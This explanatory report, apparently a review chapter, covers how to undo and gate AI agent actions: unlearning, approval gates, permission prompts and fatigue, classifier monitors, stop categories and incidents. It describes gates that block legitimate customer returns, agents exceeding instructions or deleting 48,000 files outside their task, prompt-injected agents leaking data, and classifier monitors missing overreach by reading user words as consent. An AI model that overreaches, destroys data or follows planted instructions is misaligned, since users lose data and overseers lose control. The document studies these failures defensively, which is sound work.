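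The rollback restored the model, but it did not undo the conversations from those few days or anything people had done because of bad advice in them. Similarly, if an agent keeps notes between tasks and a faulty version of the model wrote some of them, the restored version will read those notes and may follow them, so the developers have to find and remove them separately.

Returning to an earlier version of a model also discards everything the newer version learned. Developers who want to remove only part of that, such as a person's private records, need machine unlearning, which aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. Retraining the model without the data is certain to achieve this, but it is very expensive for a large model.

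A toy model shows why developers can't remove the effect of unwanted data just by subtracting the change it made during training. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's own value. Example A has the value 8 and example B has the value 4. Training on A moves the weight from 0 to 4, and training on B then leaves it at 4. Subtracting the change A made gives 0, but a model trained only on B would have a weight of 2. The subtraction fails because A also affected how far B moved the weight.

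If A had come last, the weight would have gone from 0 to 2 and then to 5, and subtracting A's change of 3 would have given the right answer. Only the latest change can be subtracted safely, and a large model goes through many changes. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yu and colleagues that the effect of unlearning depends on the order of the training stages. To match a retrained model, the developers would need a record of the whole training history. They could instead go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw the data, but they would then have to repeat all the later training.

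Methods that take less computation adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted material. Ding and colleagues collected recent evidence that gives reasons to doubt that the material is gone. Spohn and colleagues argued in 2025 that methods which change only a model's outputs leave the concept in its internal representations, where someone can recover it by rephrasing the question. Shah and colleagues showed in 2026 that supposedly forgotten information can resurface when a question uses another name for the same thing or combines several facts. A test that used only the original wording would miss both problems. Outsiders also can't rely on a developer's proof of deletion, because Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass a verification check.

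A deleted fact may survive not only in an agent's weights but also in summaries, search indexes and saved instructions that the agent derived from it. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues that withdraws everything derived from a deleted source and restores only what passes a new check. The method works only if the system has recorded what each item was derived from, and summarizing often destroys that record.

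Developers can make bad updates easier to remove by keeping what a model learns in separate parts. Some agents store new skills in small sets of extra weights and leave the main model unchanged. Deleting a set removes a bad update without retraining the main model, but it also removes any useful skills stored in that set.

All these methods assume that the developer controls every copy. When a company publishes a model's weights, other people download them to their own computers, and the company cannot delete those copies or even count them. It also cannot revoke them as it could a leaked password, because the file is all anyone needs to run the model. The company can publish a corrected version and withdraw the old one from its website, but anyone who has the old version can keep using it, copy it for others or train it further.

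## Checks before an action that cannot be undone

Publishing a file or paying a stranger may be impossible to undo, so the last useful safeguard comes before the agent acts. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a rule, a model or a person lets it through. Few people would tolerate a gate on everything an agent does, since most of its actions are harmless or easy to undo. Designers therefore usually apply more scrutiny to actions that are harder to undo.

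### How much checking an action deserves

The principle comes from comparing what a check costs with what it saves. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the check catches, L the loss that remains after the best available repair, and c the cost of one check. The check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each check costs £1. If the agent edits a file and restoring the old version takes £5 worth of work, checking each edit saves an average of 4p, far less than the check costs. If the agent makes a £2,000 payment that nobody can recover, each check saves an average of £16.

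An easy undo usually makes L small, unless the harm comes before the undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by both reversibility and impact. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The catch rate d tends to fall when reviewers get many requests, which is the main weakness of human approval.

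The easiest check is a dry run, in which software works out what an action would do without doing it. Before deleting old invoices, for example, an agent can list the files that its command would match. If it expected 40 files and the list has 4,000, that is an obvious warning. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the preview option of a file-editing tool, the file was unchanged in both tests, so a gate can let previews through and hold only the real edits. A dry run is less useful for effects outside the system, because a preview of an email shows the text but not what the recipient will do with it.

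Another option is a delay during which someone can still cancel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for medium-risk actions. The software notifies the user and waits for perhaps 30 seconds before making the action final, while riskier actions wait for explicit approval. A delay doesn't interrupt anyone, but it protects only against errors that someone notices in time. A 30-second delay therefore offers no protection when an agent works while its user is asleep.

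Commercial products combine several of these forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

### POLAR's search for a way back

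A gate that depends on whether an action can be undone has to estimate this before the action happens. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that lets an agent change something only if the software can first find a way to undo the change. Someone who knows the tools records in advance which of five relations each tool has to a possible undo, and each relation has its own score. In the table, w is that person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1.

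| Relation | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w | Turning a setting on, then off |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | w, or 0 if the condition fails | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| Another action offsets it at a known loss | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the fare difference |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
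| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate to a customer |

When the agent proposes a change, the gate works as follows:

1. It builds a snapshot of the current state from the database and the record of completed tool calls. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account.
2. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for an undo for each, checking any conditions against the snapshot.
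3. It gives the whole undo sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. If there is no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it vetoes the call and puts a fixed refusal in place of the agent's message.

Suppose an agent wants to change a customer's bags and flights. The bag change scores 0.99. The flight change has a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The whole sequence also scores 0.81 and passes. If the agent adds a confirmation email, the sequence's score drops to 0 and the gate blocks all three actions.

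Scoring a plan by its weakest step makes sense for irreversible actions, because easy repairs can't make up for an impossible one. But this method ignores the number of steps. A plan with ten steps that each score 0.81 also scores 0.81, although if the scores were independent chances of success, all ten repairs would work only 12% of the time. Kang and colleagues don't present the scores as probabilities, and in practice they are closer to labels, since the 979 approved plans received only four different values.

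The threshold matters a lot in some settings. In a separate set of airline decisions where the search had found at least one possible undo, 37% had an undo that scored at least 0.80, and all had one that scored at least 0.50. The gate also never tries the undo or simulates the state after the action, so it can approve an action whose undo would fail or erase a colleague's later work.

### Reward and prevented harm

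Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An agent earns reward by completing the customer's task correctly. They ran six models in each of the three domains, with 150 attempts per combination of model and domain. Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations.

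| Model | Change in airline tasks | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron-9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The last two models had the highest reward in airline and retail tasks without the gate, and adding it lowered their reward in both. A likely reason is that the gate often blocked correct actions. In retail, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for. All six models are small or mid-sized, so these results give little reason to expect the gate to improve the most capable agents.

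The gains for weaker agents may not come from the search for an undo either. In another test with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues let the gate use only exact reversals. No airline action has one, since even rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so the gate vetoed nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. A weak agent may do better when it can change very little, because it has fewer ways to damage the customer's records.

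Reward is also the wrong measure of safety. In ten of 100 hypothetical runs, the agent is about to cancel the wrong booking. The gate blocks the cancellation, but the agent never finishes the task, so these runs earn nothing with or without the gate. In five other runs, the gate blocks a return that the customer wanted, which turns a success into a failure. Average reward falls by 0.05 even though the gate has prevented ten harmful cancellations. A different gate could raise reward by blocking harmless mistakes without preventing any serious harm.

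Kang and colleagues recorded 1,745 blocked decisions, but these don't measure prevented harm because nobody judged whether each action was harmful and whether the customer had authorized it. The gate blocked 910 because it found no acceptable undo, 833 because the action had an outside effect, and two because the search grew too long, but these reasons don't establish that the blocks were right.

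### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi came closer to measuring harm by applying several gates to 2,158 recorded runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. A planted attack was present in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 were harmless. By the benchmark's criteria, 47 attacks succeeded, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of them to a particular action by the agent.

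They then counted approval points, the calls at which each gate would have paused for permission. Their own gate, the session guard, uses both the Reversibility Classes and the agent's earlier steps. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every later call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Gate | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
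|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard paused 11 more attack actions than a rule that asks before every write, with only nine more approval points. It loses this entire advantage if it treats opening a web page as ordinary reading. Opening a page sends a request to someone else's server, and an agent can put private data in the address it requests.

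The overall 0.5% rise in approval points is also a poor guide to what an office worker would experience. The two gates paused equally often in the 1,112 harmless customer-service runs. The 11 extra attacks all came from tasks in a simulated version of the workplace chat program Slack, and in the 21 harmless Slack runs, approval points rose by 38%, from 34 to 47. The extra pauses may still be worthwhile.

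The guard caught 29 out of 29 attacks but might not have prevented all of them. The runs had already happened, so nobody answered its requests, and a person might have approved some of the harmful actions. The count also excludes the 18 successful attacks that could not be connected with an action.

### What tools' own labels leave out

A gate needs information about what each tool does, and the easiest source is the labels that developers attach to their tools. These labels disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's registry for 118 of 481 tools; 85 labels were stricter and 33 were more lenient. If a gate requires approval for class R2 and above, using the labels instead of the registry changes its decision for 61 tools. Of these, 41 would need approval only under the labels and 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 were labelled "read-only" although the registry classed them as irreversible.

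The registry is a draft, so these differences don't measure how often the developers were wrong. But the Model Context Protocol warns against trusting labels from untrusted sources. A malicious developer could label a harmful tool "read-only" to get it past the check.

A language model can instead classify tools from their names and descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a model did this for 100 tools it had not seen before. Its labels matched those of human judges on the main kind of action for 90% of the tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. This method also relies on what developers write, since the model doesn't run the tool or read its code.

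### Whether people still read the prompts

When a gate refers an action to a person, the software shows a permission prompt, a message that lets the person allow or refuse the action. Most of the evidence on how people respond is about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

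The 93% figure doesn't prove fatigue by itself. If 99 prompts in 100 are for harmless actions, a perfectly careful person will approve 99% of them. Detecting fatigue requires knowing how people respond to the harmful ones, which ordinary usage data rarely identify.

Anthropic concluded from usage data from February 2026 that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work between one user message and the next.) The more frequent interruptions suggest that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention.

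The rise in interruptions may have other explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. The default settings also start everyone with manual approval, so some of the change may just reflect people finding the setting they prefer. The most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions are evidence that users were watching, but not that they would have recognised a harmful command.

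Monitoring can't replace approval for irreversible actions, because interrupting the agent after it has acted is too late. But only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so monitoring may be enough for most of an agent's work if another safeguard holds back the irreversible calls.

The best evidence on how much attention people pay to permission prompts comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Once in each session, while the testers worked on coding tasks, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

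This is strong evidence for fatigue, though the figures may not apply exactly to real work. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change that replaced human approval by default.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real projects. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they left fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so they had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, and the study did not measure the code's quality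 directly. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits declining effort better than growing trust alone.

Both explanations can be true, since a person can watch the general direction of the work while approving individual commands without reading them. Anthropic's August figures suggest that this happens. Users approved 97% of prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder when asked about the whole task.

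### Approval by a model

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March and began to make the default in August, gives most of these decisions to software. Fixed rules allow edits to files within the project and actions that only read data. A second model, the classifier, reviews the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

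The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly flags anything suspicious, and the second reasons about the flagged actions before deciding. In tests on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. The combined system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

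In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Simpler software has the same problem. Kang and colleagues included an untested option in POLAR that looks for consent in the customer's recent messages, and it counts words such as "please" as consent.

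When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, has a similar system. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats include an interruption for the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. When reviewers are tired and the commands are obviously dangerous, a second check by a person adds almost nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, where a careful expert may notice problems that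 the classifier misses.

Results from real sessions are similar but less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### How many prompts it takes to catch one harmful action

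In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the session guard produced 1,904 approval points in 1,209 harmless runs, a realistic rate of about 1.575 per run. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 contains a harmful action and that action always triggers a prompt, people will see about 15,750 prompts over 10,000 runs, ten of them for harmful actions.

| Share of harmful actions refused | Caught | Let through | Prompts per harmful action caught |
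|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 1,575 |
| 17%, like testers early in a session | 1.7 | 8.3 | About 9,300 |
| 5%, like testers after 50 prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | 31,500 |

Even perfectly attentive people would approve well over 1,000 harmless actions for each harmful one they caught. When attention falls from 17% to 5%, that ratio more than triples, but the number of prompts stays the same and the approval rate hardly changes. A manager who looked only at those two numbers would think the gate was working as before.

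Suppose instead that a classifier with the error rates from Anthropic's March tests reviews all 15,750 actions and refers only the suspicious ones to a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would refer about 63 harmless actions, along with 8.3 of the ten harmful ones. Roughly one in nine of the person's 71 or so prompts would then be for something harmful. If they refused only half of the harmful actions they saw, they would still stop about four of the ten, or one for every 17 prompts. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because the 0.4% comes from ordinary tool calls and a gate holds back the riskier ones. The person would also never see the 1.7 harmful actions that the classifier misses.

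### Asking a question that people can answer

Even a careful reader can't know to refuse an action if the prompt doesn't show its danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

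Sometimes no single action looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

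Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| Information in the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
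| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who had more information clearly approved fewer harmful requests, but they took about twice as long and refused slightly more harmless ones. It is less certain that stating the combined effect works better than listing the same facts in a log, because the difference could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had much more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one harmful prompt in 1,575.

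Letting people set rules in advance is another way to reduce the number of questions. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another had a model review the actions, and a third set rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category.

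The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted activity they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with separate approval. For 114 of their 140 rules, people chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they usually approved the action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133.

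Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about permission decisions. They warn that a series of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so a tool should not turn it into a standing permission. They also recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo the action, which would help people save their attention for the few decisions that are final.

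## Stopping safely: what a pause button has to do

Someone who has approved an action may realise a moment later that it was a mistake. If the agent is still working, they can try to stop it before the damage grows. Stopping safely can require more than doing nothing, even though it sounds easier than undoing the agent's work. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an incision leaves the patient at risk, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

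### Safe states

Engineers therefore define a stop as a transition to a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. An agent that sorts a photo library is in a safe state at almost any moment between tool calls, because the photos can stay half-sorted for a week. Other states are safe only for a limited time. If payday is Tuesday, an agent that pays a firm's wages can safely stay paused on Monday, but not through Tuesday unless someone else sends the money.

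The definition doesn't work when the system can't reach a safe state in the time available. If an aircraft's flight controls fail at 30,000 feet, the nearest safe state is on a runway that may be half an hour away. A fail-safe system, such as a fuse, reaches a safe state when it fails, while a fail-operational system has to keep working through the failure, usually with a backup.

Many agents look fail-safe but control something that isn't. If an agent managing a data centre's cooling is stopped, the servers keep producing heat, so the pause button has to hand the cooling over to something simpler, such as a thermostat with a fixed setting. If the agent fails once in 1,000 hours and the thermostat is out of order 1% of the time, both will be unavailable about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years. This assumes that they fail independently, but if they share a temperature sensor, one fault can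 disable both.

### The three stop categories

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories for machines, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains. The standard doesn't cover software agents, but each category has a fairly close counterpart for them.

| Category | In a machine | In a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts at once | Kill the agent's program and cancel its access to every tool |
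| 1 | Halt under control, then cut the power | Finish or reverse the current step, then cancel access |
| 2 | Halt under control and leave the power on | Make no more tool calls, but keep the context, connections and access |

Category 0 is the simplest, but it gives no control over how the machine comes to rest. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the motor coasts to a stop, provided no outside force acts on it. A heavy wheel may keep turning for some time, and a raised load may fall. Similarly, killing an agent won't cancel a deletion request it has already sent to a database or a transfer it has already sent to a bank.

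A category 1 stop avoids leaving a step half done, but it needs a deadline because a program might never finish its step. Cloud software commonly signals a program to finish, then kills it if it takes too long. Kubernetes allows 30 seconds by default. Software outside the agent has to enforce the deadline, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand the order to stop.

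wenglor's *Stop Category* notes that engineers may use categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2, which is only for changing the operating mode. With the power still on, a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again. The pause button in an agent's chat window usually works like category 2. That suits a user who wants to add a missing detail and let the agent carry on, which is the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code. In an emergency it is a poor choice, because an agent that still has its passwords and connections can resume the harmful action. A well-designed agent probably needs more than one kind of stop. The industrial robots made by Universal Robots, whose *Stop Categories* describes their stops, use all three, depending on the circumstances.

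### Driverless cars and the minimal risk condition

Designers of driverless cars call their safe state the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when it can't continue its trip. Despite the name, this definition requires only a lower risk, not necessarily the lowest possible. Under a United Nations working paper on automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but how it gets there can depend on the situation.

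On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the investigators' reports to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly classifies the crash as a side impact |
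| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect and see it already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi stopped for a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, to reach its minimal risk condition. Staying where it was would have been safer. The second stop was partly luck, because the software had detected the slipping wheel but not the person. Without that detection, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

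Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited briefly for the remote operators, even if that meant blocking traffic. He suggests that its designers may have been reacting to public criticism of robotaxis that had previously stopped and blocked the road. He also recommends that a car never move after a crash until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. This is a reason to keep an agent's automatic clean-up after a stop to a minimum, since the clean-up depends on the agent's account of events, which may just have proved wrong.

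Waiting for help can fail too. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes to request confirmation from a remote worker. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the company as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests led to a backlog. Some cars stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes, and some blocked each other.

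Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises this to 100, 600 requests will be unanswered after ten minutes, and the next car will wait 15 minutes. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. A fallback that works for one car may not work for hundreds that need it at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped taxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire.

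Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard of safety, so that a car can't meet it by stopping anywhere. An earlier piece published by Stanford CIS (2022) separates the condition a system can attain from the one people should expect of a vehicle in that place. A system that can't reach the expected condition should still reduce the risk as far as it can, but it has failed. The same distinction would be useful for agents. A log entry that reads "agent stopped" records what the software attained, and someone still has to check whether the files and accounts are in a condition their owner would accept.

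Waymo's pause of November 2026 applied to part of its service, not to individual cars. On 5 November three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides that same day in every market that had them, although the ban covered only California. The company continued to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel. Withdrawing only the failed function is often better than stopping everything, provided the operator knows which function failed.

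### How a stop command can itself cause harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts of a system, even when every part works as designed. Aviation and car engineers use it widely. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language-model agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They start with the people an agent affects, list what those people could lose, and work back to the behaviour that would cause each loss.

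In standard STPA, engineers also identify how each command in a system could be unsafe, and sort these ways into four kinds. They normally do this for commands such as "brake" or "open the valve", but the four kinds apply equally well to "stop".

| How the stop command goes wrong | On the road | In a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Waymo's cars drive on into a construction zone | An agent deletes the wrong folder overnight and no alarm goes off |
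| Given when harmful | A taxi halts in the middle of an intersection | An operator halts a data migration halfway |
| Given too early or too late | Cruise's taxi brakes about half a second too late to avoid the pedestrian | An operator stops an agent after it has moved a meeting but before it has notified anyone |
| Held too long or released too soon | Cruise's taxi stays still for a twentieth of a second | A paused agent resumes on a timer before anyone has found the fault |

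Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each one from the old database as it goes. Someone presses stop after 40,000. Neither database is now complete, and if the firm's website reads only the new one, 60% of customers can't log in. Letting the agent finish might have done less harm than stopping it.

The firm can avoid this by having the agent copy all the records first, check the copies, switch the website to the new database and delete the old records last. The website then always has a complete set to read, so someone can stop the agent at almost any time without locking customers out. The firm must also carry over any changes that customers make during the copying. Software designers can often create safe states where none existed, which is much harder on a freeway.

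Restarting needs the same care. Suppose the agent was instead converting 100,000 prices from pounds to pence and stopped after 40,000. If it restarts from the beginning, it will multiply the first 40,000 by 100 again, and a £4 item will cost £400. The agent's software therefore has to record its progress somewhere the stop can't erase it.

The meeting example comes from a calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues use to illustrate their method. One rule requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after changing an event. A category 0 stop between the two steps would break that rule, and people would turn up at the wrong time. A category 1 stop could treat the change and the emails as a single transaction. Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to check each tool call against such rules. They have tested the idea in a formal model but have not yet built it into a working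 agent.

Deciding when to release a stop is hard because a stopped system gives little evidence about whether it is fixed. On factory machines, releasing the emergency button must not restart the machine by itself, so somebody has to give a separate command. California has set a stricter condition and will lift its restrictions on Waymo only when the company shows that its corrective actions have worked. There is some reason for this condition, since Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in the state for the second time in 2026, so at least one restart came before the cars could reliably avoid construction zones.

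### Stopping an agent that works faster than people

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files in 103 seconds. The story rests on his own Reddit post, which has since been deleted. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* and other outlets retold it. He had asked the agent to rebuild a test copy of his project without touching the originals. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the test copy contained junctions, which look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk. While clearing the test copy, the agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into his working files.

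The average rate was 48,000 / 103, or about 466 files a second. If the agent worked at a steady pace, the number of files lost depends on how soon a stop takes effect:

files lost = 466 × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds for the stop to work)

| Total delay | Files lost |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 466 |
| 10 seconds | 4,660 |
| 30 seconds | 13,980 |
| 60 seconds | 27,960 |
| 103 seconds | 48,000 |

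A person would do well to see an unexpected list of file names, work out what it means and reach for the keyboard within ten seconds. During a 30-second deadline for an orderly halt, like the one in Kubernetes, the agent could delete another 14,000 files. In this case the developer could not have stopped the deletion, because they learned of it only afterwards, from the agent's message.

People can't react much faster, so designers have to limit how much an agent can do before anyone reacts, for example by limiting its rate. At five deletions a second, an agent would delete 50 files during a ten-second delay instead of 4,660. But a rate limit also slows legitimate work. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the incident, reports that the agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. At five a second, those 7,300 would have taken 24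 minutes.

A limit on the total number of actions lets the agent work at full speed but stops it at a fixed number. If the developer had expected about 7,300 deletions, he could have set the limit at 8,000. Even if all of the first 8,000 had been live files, the loss would have been about a sixth of what it was. The limit would have worked even if he had been asleep. But a total that suits a large job gives little protection in a small one, so the limit has to change with the task.

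A limit on the agent's scope would have prevented the loss. The agent needed to delete files only in the test copy, so the operating system could have blocked deletions anywhere else. The check has to use each file's real location, because a file reached through a junction has an address that appears to be inside the test copy. A rule that checked only the address would have allowed the deletion.

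Stock exchanges have used automatic limits of this kind for decades, because people can't follow computerised trading in real time. In the United States, all share trading normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, the markets close for the day. The halt applies whether or not the fall is justified, and gives people time to find out. An automatic limit on agents can realistically aim to do the same.

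Trading halts also show how such a limit can backfire. In January 2016 China introduced halts at 5% and 7%, which closed its markets early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators then withdrew the rule, which critics blamed for encouraging investors to sell before the next halt. An agent's limits won't cause a panic, but limits set too close to its normal level of activity will keep interrupting harmless jobs until someone turns the limits off.

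### What a stop has to reach

An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers, but an agent's work may be spread over many places. Suppose an agent starts a background script that deletes old files, schedules a report for midnight and gives parts of its task to three other agents. If the user then closes the agent's window, the model stops producing tool calls, but the script may keep running, the report will still go out, and the other agents will carry on with their instructions unsupervised.

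A complete stop has to cover the programs the agent has started, its scheduled jobs, any messages still waiting to go out, and the agents it has delegated work to, along with anything they have started. The software that runs the agent should keep a list of all these, since the agent may forget an item or leave it out. The agents also need to share a single set of limits. If each agent may delete five files a second and one agent can create 20 more, the group can delete 105 a second.

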